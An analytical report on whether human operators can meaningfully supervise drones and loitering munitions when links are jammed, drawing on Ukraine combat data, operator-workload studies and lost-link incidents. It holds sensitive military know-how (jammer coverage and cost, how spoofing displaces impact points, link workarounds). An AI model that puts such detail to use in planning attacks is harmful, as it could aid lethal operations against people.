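An operator who cycles through ten video feeds, watching each for one second, leaves every feed unwatched for nine seconds at a time. A munition flying at 100 km/h covers 250 metres in those nine seconds. Software can reduce the problem by drawing the operator's attention to the feed that matters, but the operator then depends on the software to identify that feed correctly.

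Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, ran two online experiments on how well people keep track of a group. The 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to report the colour of the one that vanished in each clip. Small changes in group size between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the group grew by eight or more, participants did worse than with an unchanged group of the same size, and some described feeling panicked. Jamming could cause similar jumps, because several feeds may drop out and return together. Hunt and colleagues point out that the number of robots an operator can manage depends on the interface and the task.

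One person can direct a far larger group of robots by giving up control of each one. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one commander ran a swarm of mixed ground and air robots without driving them. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play", like a quarterback, and made small adjustments to it. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

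That is good evidence that one person can task a hundred robots, but it does little to show that one person could stop any particular one of them. A dive lasts seconds, so it could begin and end within a single period of overload.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is over-trust in a machine's output. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A munition might outline a vehicle on the operator's screen and label it a tank. The operator can check the label against a clear picture, but if the picture is blurred or frozen, the label may be the only information available.

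The Modern War Institute describes an experiment with flight crews in which automated cues were sometimes wrong. Crews with the automation followed wrong cues more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less among themselves before deciding. The automation had weakened the cross-checking that usually catches mistakes.

Soldiers may be less susceptible than civilians to wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In trials where the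 AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials. Such distrust can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it under stress.

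These results apply only partly to a jammed video feed. The comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. It also tested only wrong recommendations, not missing alarms, which are a particular risk for an operator whose job is to veto attacks. Horowitz cautioned, in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military.

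### Whether supervision is nominal even over a good link

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a human "on the loop" ends up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions in combat, whatever the state of the link. Its main evidence comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds to act. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, and the system automatically engaged and shot down another friendly aircraft.

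Neither failure came from a crew losing contact with its weapon, so the cases show that a working connection is not enough. But people study these two cases because they ended in disaster, and they do not show how often crews correctly held fire. The second case also looks more like a misunderstanding of the controls than excessive trust in the machine's judgement.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) objects that writers on military AI often assume automation bias without testing it and overlook the contrary tendency to distrust machines when the stakes are high. He tested the assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a replica of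 a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the paper that seems at odds with this result. The passage recounts reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such rapid approvals are probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the problem was the rules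 of engagement more than the operators' trust in the system.

Shereshevsky's reply is strong against the claim that people inevitably defer to machines, but it does not address the shortage of time, because his participants were judging proposed strikes, not watching a weapon dive. A munition that begins its dive 500 metres from the target takes 18 seconds to arrive. An operator who needs the full seven seconds to understand the scene, plus 0.4 seconds for the link, could still stop it with ten seconds to spare. In the last 39 metres, even an operator who reacted in one second would be too late. Supervision is therefore nominal at the end of every dive, and for much more of the attack when the weapon chooses its target late or one person is watching ten weapons.

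## How much communication is lost in practice, and how much is kept

It is harder to find out how often operators have a usable link than how well they cope with a poor one. Armies keep their jamming records secret, and most published figures from Ukraine are for lost drones rather than lost links. Drone losses are a poor measure of link losses, because gunfire can bring down a drone with a working link and a drone that loses its link can still fly home.

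### What the loss counts measure

The best-known early figures come from *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al., November 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It found that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. A quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, lasted around three flights on average, and a fixed-wing drone around six. The 90% is therefore the share of drones eventually lost, not the loss rate per flight, which was roughly one in three for quadcopters.

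Only about a third of missions succeeded, because many drones that came back had achieved nothing. Some found no target where the crew expected one. Some crews flew without transmitting, to avoid attention, and the target had moved by the time they landed the drone and saw the pictures. Russian forces also struck control stations on the ground. More often, according to Zabrodskyi et al., missions failed because of disruption in flight: electronic warfare against a drone under control, dazzled sensors, or the loss of satellite navigation. Jack Watling, a co-author, wrote in *The Spectator* that the lost drones fell "mainly to electronic warfare". That is good evidence that jamming was the leading cause of losses in early 2022, but it gives no percentage and does not separate drones that lost contact with their operator from drones that lost their position.

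In the RUSI report *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and reported at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front. According to the trade site UAS Vision, the losses figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers who spoke to RUSI in April and May 2023. The figure includes losses from every cause and cannot be used to calculate a failure rate without the number of flights.

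Loss counts have since become even less informative, because a first-person-view drone is lost whether it hits a tank or falls in a field. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine was using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

Figures for long-range attacks are of little use for measuring the effect of jamming. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes a RUSI finding that less than 10% of the munitions in Ukraine's strikes on Russia reached a target. Against well-protected sites, about 10 drones got through from a salvo of 100 to 150. Those sites have missiles and guns as well as jammers, so the figure reflects the strength of Russian defences as a whole.

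### One team's flights, cause by cause

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a much more useful breakdown. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics on the flights of a Ukrainian first-person-view drone team he served with for six months in 2024 and 2025, in a sector of the Donbas with some of the heaviest fighting.

| Outcome | Share of flights |
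|---|---|
| The drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down, because nobody had warned the team | About 3% |
| Signals from another drone interfered | At least 3% |
| The drone hit the target but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Other causes, including dead batteries, pilot error and collisions | About 10% (the remainder) |

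Enemy jamming caused just over half of the failures, and radio interference of all kinds caused nearly two-thirds. Pilot error also contributed. Jajcay says even experienced operators routinely missed their targets or flew into trees and power lines.

The 31% leaves out missions that never took off. When Jajcay includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate falls from 43% to between 20 and 30%. That implies 30 to 53 of every 100 requested missions stayed on the ground. He does not say how many of those were due to jamming. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and winter darkness grounded most of the rest for 14 hours a day. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating, which pushed the 31% up.

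Some of the 43% may have struck when the pilot could no longer see the target or turn the drone away. Near the ground, hills and buildings often blocked the signal even without jamming. Pilots sometimes got round this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way.

Jajcay does not say how many flights he counted, and one team in a heavily jammed sector cannot represent the whole front. Most of the team's drones used cheap analogue radios without frequency hopping. His figures are still the best guide here to how often jamming ends an attack, because he separates the causes of failure and saw them first-hand. They suggest that enemy jamming brought down about one flight in three in a bad sector with basic equipment. He writes that flying was effectively impossible when jammers were on, but that at other times the link often held all the way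 to the target.

### Moves and countermoves on the radio

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces how the two sides reached that point. In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers. Ukrainian crews added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, which had extended the range to 10.5 km by autumn.

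First-person-view drones arrived in early 2023, and armies responded with smaller jammers. By the end of that year, soldiers had jammers weighing 1 to 30 kg that they could carry or mount on a vehicle, while specialist units listened for the channels that enemy drones were using and jammed those. The small jammers also disrupted their own side's drones. Jajcay recalls that Ukrainian infantry switched theirs on whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Russian jamming likewise grounded Russian drones.

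Operators next moved to other frequencies. Molloy reports that drones mostly used two radio bands in 2023 but had spread over a far wider range by 2025. Jammers then had to cover much more spectrum, and neither side had enough of them to do so along the whole front. Radios also changed from analogue to digital, with frequency hopping, which made drone video much harder to intercept. One of Molloy's interviewees explains that anyone with a portable receiver could watch an analogue drone's video and work out what it was about to attack.

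The extent of the change is less clear. Jajcay, writing in mid-2025, called digital links and frequency hopping rare on first-person-view drones, whereas Molloy describes a general move towards them by 2026. Both accounts could be true if the better radios spread quickly in between, or if they reached well-supplied units first. A crew that finds a clear channel keeps both video and control until the enemy jams that channel too.

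Crowded channels limited communication even without enemy interference. In busy sectors, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of channels, and Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. Some drones now carry a Ukrainian SIM card and connect through the mobile phone network instead. This lets an operator stay in contact at long range wherever there is coverage, but it depends on masts and phone companies in the country under attack.

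### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It carries a spool of glass fibre, about as thick as a hair, that unwinds behind it as it flies. Pulses of light in the fibre carry the operator's commands to the drone and its video back. The drone also gives off no radio signal that would reveal it or its pilot.

Ukrainian engineers built such drones in 2022, but one of Molloy's interviewees says 500 metres of cable cost his company $1,000. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented a Russian version in March 2024, and Molloy says Ukrainians copied it within a week. Kostiuk and colleagues date Russia's push for mass production to November 2024.

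The fibre lets the operator both monitor the drone and intervene, even where radio is weakest. A pilot can fly along a road at knee height, behind a building or down a basement staircase and still have a clear picture. The link adds almost no delay, so the remaining delay is the operator's reaction time.

The range of drones controlled by cable has grown quickly. Molloy gives 15 to 25 km as typical in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50 km and Russian attempts to reach 65 km. A longer cable makes the spool heavier, so the drone can carry less explosive and is slower and clumsier. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly to protect the cable that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns.

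If the fibre snags and breaks, the operator loses the picture and the controls together, without the video blurring first as a warning. Jajcay, who had not flown fibre drones himself, adds that they cannot easily circle or double back because the cable may tangle. A pilot who is unsure of a target can break off but may be unable to return for a second look, and so has a reason to continue the attack.

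Cost and supply also limit the use of fibre-optic drones. In mid-2025 a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio version, and Ukrainian units were chronically short of the cable type. Ukraine and Russia both bought spools from China, though Ukraine has since begun to make its own fibre. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* describes footage that reportedly shows a Chinese-made 50 km spool for Russian drones. Used cable has also become a hazard. Around the city of Pokrovsk it lay so thickly that it wound round vehicles' wheels and stopped them.

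Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the case when they say that fibre made the jamming race "obsolete". Several pilots whom Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre drones, one of Molloy's interviewees insists that radio drones are still relevant, and in 2026 Russia was still paying for expensive new jammers.

### Satellite links and the companies that run them

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, uses more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit. A terminal on the drone exchanges data with whichever satellite is overhead, and the network relays it to an operator who may be hundreds of kilometres away. Because the radio path runs upwards, the horizon and most hills no longer block it, and ordinary ground-based jammers have less effect.

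The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of plywood and foam that normally has a range of about 30 km. In January 2026, illegally obtained Starlink terminals let Russian crews steer Molniyas and larger drones onto moving trucks as much as 100 km behind the front. Ukraine's defence minister said the drones resisted jamming and their operators could control them in real time.

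SpaceX ended this on 1 February by blocking Russian users at Ukraine's request. Within days, only terminals that Ukraine had registered worked there. A Ukrainian brigade's spokesperson then reported fewer Russian assaults and drone flights, and a Russian drone unit stopped publishing the locations of its strikes. Ukrainian officials have an interest in presenting the block as a success, but the unit's silence also suggests that it worked. A Ukrainian commander thought Russia would need about six months to find a substitute.

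One company's decision had thus cut more links, over a wider area, than Ukraine's jammers had. Ukraine faces the same risk. Kostiuk and colleagues warn about its reliance on a single provider, which can also switch off service by area, and describe Ukrainian efforts to combine several satellite and ground networks so that communication continues if one is lost. While the service works, the operator can watch and intervene, though with more delay than over a cable. Terminals on ground robots also lose their connection under trees.

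Russia has partly replaced Starlink with mesh networks, in which long-range Shahed drones relay one another's signals to the operator. An operator can stay in touch with a drone as long as one route through the others survives. On 1 February, four Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near the town of Ternivka and killed at least 12 people. Beskrestnov reported that these drones were on a mesh network and that their operators could control them. If he is right, the operators could have stopped the attack, so a better link would not have saved the passengers.

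### Jamming Starlink

After Russia lost its access to Starlink, it tried to disrupt Ukraine's. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, told NV that Russia first jammed Starlink near Kharkiv in 2023 and made no widespread attempt to do so again until 2026. Another account of his reports dates the first jamming to 2024. By 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starlink links were hitting supply trucks well behind the Russian front.

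The new jammer is the Volna Kupol Garant, or "Wave Dome Guarantor", a set of six trailers with dish antennas that transmit towards the satellites. Ukraine identified it in June 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Ukraine had found ten of the systems by July and destroyed two. A crew commander in the regiment that hit one said his Starlink drones "flew without problems" afterwards. This is one soldier's account of one place, but it is evidence that the jammer had been working.

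Beskrestnov estimates that each system blocks Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* (2026) calculates that a circle of this area has a radius of about 2.5 km. The operator would have a good link across most of the front, but a drone flying at 100 km/h towards a target in the middle of the circle would be out of contact for the last 90 seconds of its approach.

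Whether the operator loses video or commands first depends on how the jammer works. If it stops the satellite from receiving, as Beskrestnov says it does, it blocks the drone's video but not the operator's commands. However, a satellite terminal has to keep replying to stay connected, so the commands probably fail soon afterwards. Thomas Withington of RUSI told The Insider he doubted that a jammer on the ground could send a strong enough signal into orbit. Anton Zemlianyi, a Ukrainian analyst, told the same outlet he thought that it might disturb reception at either end but would not harm the satellite itself. Neither objection rules out a local effect, which Ukrainian soldiers have reported.

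Withington also argues that $1.5 million is too much to pay for a circle that a drone can fly around. That is a good argument against covering a whole territory, but a weaker one for a road or a depot, where the drone has to enter the circle to reach its target. About 60 systems placed end to end would cover 300 km of road and cost $90 million. Russia's larger difficulty is that such a powerful transmitter is easy to find. Ukraine destroyed one of the two within hours of detecting it.

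Later in 2026 the Russian state news agency TASS reported that mass production of the jammers had begun. It quoted an industry source who said that dozens of them together could make Starlink collapse temporarily. Nothing so far supports that claim, and the observed effect has been local.

### Guidance on board

Both sides have also fitted drones with cameras and small computers that can finish an attack after the link drops. Kostiuk and colleagues say the pilot typically hands over control for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain is most likely to cut the link. Ukrainian makers began adding simple versions in 2024. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia's use of machine vision grew in May 2025.

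Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink* says that the American-designed Hornet can find targets by itself but that a human operator approves them. Approval needs a link, if only briefly. After approval the drone may no longer need its operator, but an operator who then notices a mistake needs the link as much as before. The article's argument that such drones leave the new Russian jammer with nothing to disrupt therefore does not fully hold for the Hornet, its own example.

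Onboard guidance therefore differs from every other answer to jamming in the contest. It keeps the attack going without keeping anyone in contact.

| Method | Monitoring | Intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing channels and hopping | Kept while the link holds | Kept while the link holds | Stronger or better-informed jamming; crowded channels |
| Relays and mesh networks | Kept while a route survives | Kept while a route survives | More aircraft to fly and lose |
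| Fibre-optic cable | Kept up to impact | Kept up to impact | A break ends both at once; limited range |
| Satellite link | Kept over long distances | Kept over long distances | Local jamming; the provider can withdraw service |
| Onboard guidance | Not kept | Not kept | Nobody can correct an error after contact ends |

### From Ukraine to the western Pacific

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would strain these methods differently. No such war has been fought, so conclusions drawn from Ukraine's experience are partly calculation and partly forecast.

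The most certain difference is distance, since the Taiwan Strait is roughly 100 miles (160 km) wide. By the rule of thumb for line of sight, an operator on one shore with an antenna 8 feet up could reach a drone near the other shore only if it flew above about 4,600 feet. The horizon would cut the link as the drone descended to attack, even without jamming. Two relay drones at 200 feet could bridge the gap if the attacking drone also stayed at 200 feet, but the operator would need a third to keep contact through a dive to sea level. Open water would at least have none of the trees and buildings that made Jajcay's team lose so many signals near the ground.

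Jamming is also more effective when the operator is farther from the drone. In the earlier free-space example, the jamming reached the drone 30 dB stronger than the signal from an operator 10 km away. If the operator were 160 km away, the operator's signal would be 256 times weaker, and the jamming would be 54 dB stronger than it. More power and better antennas could make up some of the difference, but a satellite or a relay close to the drone would be more practical.

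Fibre-optic drones could not cross the strait, since even the 65 km range that Russia is reportedly attempting is less than half its width. Troops defending a beach or a port could still use them at the ranges common in Ukraine, but they would need to have stockpiled cable beforehand. China supplies much of the cable that both sides have used in the present war, and it would have no reason to keep supplying an enemy.

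An attacker at long range therefore depends heavily on satellites. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Russia's BM-35 drone, with a Starlink terminal, had a range of up to 500 km, and a Russian blogger claimed that several flew over Kyiv for more than four hours in January 2026. These combat reports make it plausible that an operator could control drones over distances greater than the width of the strait, but Ukraine had no weapon at the time designed to jam Starlink on a large scale.

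China might be able to deny Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that this would take at least 935 high-powered airborne jammers, or 2,000 weaker ones, according to Inside GNSS. Their estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial, but it roughly agrees with the Russian experience. Each Volna Kupol Garant system covers 20 square kilometres, so covering the same area would take about 1,800 of them and cost about $2.7 billion.

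Those numbers suggest that jamming is unlikely to black out Starlink completely, but China would not need it to. It could concentrate jammers around a landing beach or a group of ships, where American operators would most want to see what their weapons were about to hit. Inside GNSS notes that China also has other means of attacking satellites, most of them undisclosed, which could affect a much larger area. However, heavy jamming would also cause problems for Chinese forces, as it has for the Russians, and every jammer would reveal its position. China is also building three large satellite networks, so it would have its own links to protect.

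American weapons have already faced jamming by a near-peer, Russia, in Ukraine. Kostiuk and colleagues, citing Ukrainian interviewees, say the accuracy of the Excalibur artillery shell fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. That figure concerns satellite navigation, not a command link, but it is relevant to the Pacific because a pilot who loses GPS over open sea has no roads or tree lines to follow. Jajcay expects purpose-built Western loitering munitions such as the Switchblade to resist jamming better than his team's drones did, but he gives no count to support this.

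Horowitz writes that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications". This forecast is reasonable if it means that communications will be intermittent rather than absent. In Ukraine, links have often failed locally, especially near defended targets, while many operators elsewhere on the same front kept a usable picture. A force that expected the same in the Pacific would plan for operators to have contact during much of a flight and lose it near the end. If it expected no contact at all, it would have to settle every question about the target before launch or leave it to the weapon.

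## What a weapon does when contact is lost and when it returns

A drone that loses contact follows instructions stored in it beforehand. Designers decide which responses the autopilot offers, and the crew usually picks one and sets details such as the route home. For small drones, Sharifi and colleagues list hovering, returning home and making a forced landing as typical responses, depending on how the autopilot is set up. These suit a drone that carries a camera or a parcel, but an armed drone may also have instructions to continue its attack.

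If the limit for treating a link as lost is five seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres before its stored instructions take over. A half-second limit cuts that to about 12 metres, but many flights will then end because of harmless interruptions. Designers can also program a sequence of responses. According to Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009), the American Predator often lost contact, and its pilots kept updating a pattern for it to circle in when that happened. If the link stayed down for too long, the Predator headed home to re-establish it.

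### Seven possible instructions

| Stored instruction | What a person has already decided | What nobody can change without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The route and where it ends | The route, even if the airfield has since come under attack |
| Wait | Where to circle, and for how long | The place and the time limit |
| Land | Where landing is acceptable, or that anywhere will do | The landing, whoever is underneath and whoever finds the weapon |
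| Destroy itself | Where debris may fall | The explosion, even if contact would have returned a second later |
| Continue to a fixed point | The place to strike | The strike, even if a bus has stopped there |
| Attack a chosen target | The object to strike | The attack, even if the object turns out to be an ambulance |
| Search for a new target | The area, the period and the kinds of target | The weapon's choice of object |

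Returning or waiting postpones the attack, so a person can still decide on it if contact comes back. But a drone flying home may lead the enemy to its crew, and one that circles in a known pattern burns fuel and is easier to shoot down.

A weapon that has landed is still live, whether on the ground or in the water. A sea drone that fishermen found on the Greek island of Lefkada in May 2026 shows the danger, although jamming was apparently not the cause. Souliotis and Maltezou (2026) report in *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* that investigators blamed a technical failure. Greece says the craft was Ukrainian, which Kyiv denies. It was full of explosives, and To Vima reports that it still had battery power ten hours after its discovery, until Greek military personnel disconnected the cables. Preliminary findings indicate that the trigger had not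 been activated.

Self-destruction would prevent that and keep the enemy from capturing the drone. But it also lets the enemy destroy every drone within range of a jammer, and the debris falls on whoever is below. It is easier to justify for a cheap munition over a battlefield than for a large aircraft over a town. Predators and Reapers had no self-destruct mechanism in 2009, so ground troops or a crewed aircraft had to deal with any that went astray.

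A drone that loses contact and continues to a fixed point is much like an artillery shell, because nobody can recall either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a long-range drone may fly for hours after a person last checked the target. This delay matters much more for a road junction, where the traffic changes, than for a bridge. Onboard guidance can instead pursue a particular vehicle that an operator chose before contact failed. In a weapon that searches for new targets, software selects the target as well.

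### American drones that lost contact

The best-known failure of a lost-link plan happened over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. Controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone flown by satellite link, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring the drone down. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that the order to do so came after crews had tried every way to regain control.

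Leaked Pentagon documents later provided more details. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which relays a New York Times report on the documents, an F-15E fighter fired a missile that disabled the Reaper's engine. The controller regained contact at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

The Reaper had lost contact with its operators, but these accounts contain no suggestion that it had computed a false position and no claim that jamming was the cause. It should have circled and then flown home, but it kept flying toward the border. Both the link and the plan for losing the link had failed, and only a pilot in another aircraft prevented the armed drone from leaving the country. The United States could send that pilot because nobody was contesting the sky over northern Afghanistan. A force fighting a near-peer could not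 count on reaching a stray drone in time, particularly a small one.

Such losses were not rare. Five months earlier, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact and crashed instead of returning to base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) describes how Russian forces also had to shoot down one of their own drones, a large, stealthy S-70, after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory in October 2024. Why it flew out of control is a matter of speculation.

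An aircraft can also be lost when its stored plan works as designed. In 2017, one crew had just handed an MQ-9 to another crew for landing when the picture from the drone failed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's accident report, the crew cut the uplink about a minute later, as emergency procedures required, so that the drone would start its stored emergency route. The landing crew had tried to send a new route, but it never arrived. The drone followed the previous crew's route, which led away from the airfield and switched off its transmitters. It did not have enough fuel to reach every point on that route, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the picture failed.

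Here too the drone had lost contact but could still determine its position, and it correctly followed a route that was out of date. The accident also shows why an operator who has lost only the picture may deliberately give up the command link, because a drone following a known plan can be safer than one steered by a crew that can't see where it is going. The plan must be current, though, and the crew can update it only while the link is up.

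A more recent case is harder to classify. On 15 December 2025 Turkish F-16s shot down a drone that had come in from the Black Sea and that the defence ministry judged to be out of control, according to Bianet's *Turkey warns Russia, Ukraine over Black Sea drone incident*. Defence24 took its straight flight path as a strong sign that it had lost its command link, since many drones then follow a preset route or hold their last heading until the fuel runs out. That is plausible, but a drone on a preset route flies just as straight when its link is working. Nobody had established where the drone came from or what had happened to its link.

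### Drones sent astray by false navigation

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, and some of the drones came down in countries that were not at war. One hit a power station chimney at Auvere in Estonia on 25 March. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that another struck an empty oil tank on 7 May in Rezekne, a Latvian city nearly 50 km from the Russian border. Two more fell in Finland in late March. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports Lithuania's defence minister as saying that some were loaded with explosives, and The Star's *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) reports that explosives were found beside the debris of a suspected Ukrainian drone in Lithuania that month.

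These look like cases of false navigation. Advance's *The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang* explains that most long-range drones combine a preprogrammed route with satellite navigation. Such a drone may have no operator to lose contact with. From launch, it follows the instruction to continue to a fixed point, and nothing makes it turn back when its position is wrong. Some long-range drones carry a video link, so an individual drone may have lost both the link and accurate navigation.

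Spoofing shifts the point where the drone comes down. If false signals make a drone compute a position 40 km east of its real one, it flies until the computed position matches the target, which leaves it 40 km west of the target. If the target is a port close to a border, the drone may hit something in the neighbouring country. Jamming leaves the drone with no satellite position, so it must rely on its compass and motion sensors, whose errors build up along the way. A heading error of one degree over 800 km puts it about 14 km to one side.

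Officials disagree about whether Russia aimed the drones at its neighbours. Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters it had intelligence that Russia was diverting them deliberately, and Lithuania's foreign minister said the same, according to The Durango Herald. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* calls claims of a systematic takeover exaggerated and navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible. Navigation errors are the better explanation given what is publicly known, because steering a drone to a chosen place takes much more precise spoofing than throwing it off course, and most of the drones did no damage, crashing in open fields or flying back out.

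Even the link to jamming is only probable. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) called it likely after the first crashes. A Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine was deliberately flying its drones close to the Baltic border so that Russia would hesitate to fire at them. Kyiv denies this, but if it is true, a small error would be enough to carry a drone across.

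By December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen there, according to the Estonian defence minister in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He listed Russian jamming and gunfire, route-setting mistakes and technical faults as possible causes. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period, so at most about 2% crossed the border.

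One of the 39 came on the night of 11 November, when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). It flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and the minister had no confirmed explanation. It was still able to fly across three countries, which suggests the cause was a wrong position or a wrong route rather than gunfire.

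Jamming can also be used to excuse an incursion that may have been deliberate. Around 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO forces shot down up to four. Belarus's chief of the general staff said some had lost their course because of Russian and Ukrainian jamming, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Poland's foreign minister replied that an accident on that scale "defies imagination", Newsday reports, and Withington, the RUSI specialist, also thought the incursion looked deliberate.

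The number of drones is weaker evidence than the minister suggested, because one jammer can mislead every drone in its area at once. Meduza adds that the Gerbera, one of the types involved, is a cheap Russian drone that probably has a basic satellite antenna and often veers off course. UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?* reports that one carrying about two kilograms of explosives had already turned up some 100 km inside Lithuania in July 2025. But Gerberas had never strayed in such numbers before. The cause may have been jamming or an order, but there is no sign that it was a broken command link.

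False navigation undermines most of the instructions in the table, because the drone must know where it is to return, wait over a set place or fly to a fixed point. It also defeats a geofence, a stored boundary outside which the weapon may not attack. If the geofence allows attacks only inside Russia, a drone over Latvia that computes a position inside Russia will still be allowed to attack. Comparing the satellite position with motion sensors or a camera view of the ground can reveal the error if the drone has that equipment, but the designers must also have decided what the drone should do when the results differ.

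### The danger when contact returns

The return of a lost link helped to cause an MQ-9 crash in August 2023 because the crew were not ready to take over. The drone lost its uplink as it touched down on a runway and automatically took off again. Four seconds after the uplink came back, the aircraft stalled. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward and pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse, and the drone hit the runway. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed both the loss of the uplink and the crew, who had not followed the go-around procedure or checked their throttle and pitch settings while the link was down.

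A weapon may regain permission to attack when its link returns. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a loitering munition operating within limits a commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys obscure the target. The software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then the link flickers back, or a target track stays steady for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, either improvement alone may be enough to restore full permission.

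Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". He would have designers do four things:

- Before deployment, they would list what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. The list might cover the health of the sensors, the identity of the target, the reliability of the position and whether an operator is available.
- A failure of any mandatory condition would withdraw the permission at once. To restore it, the weapon would need good data that persist, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination.
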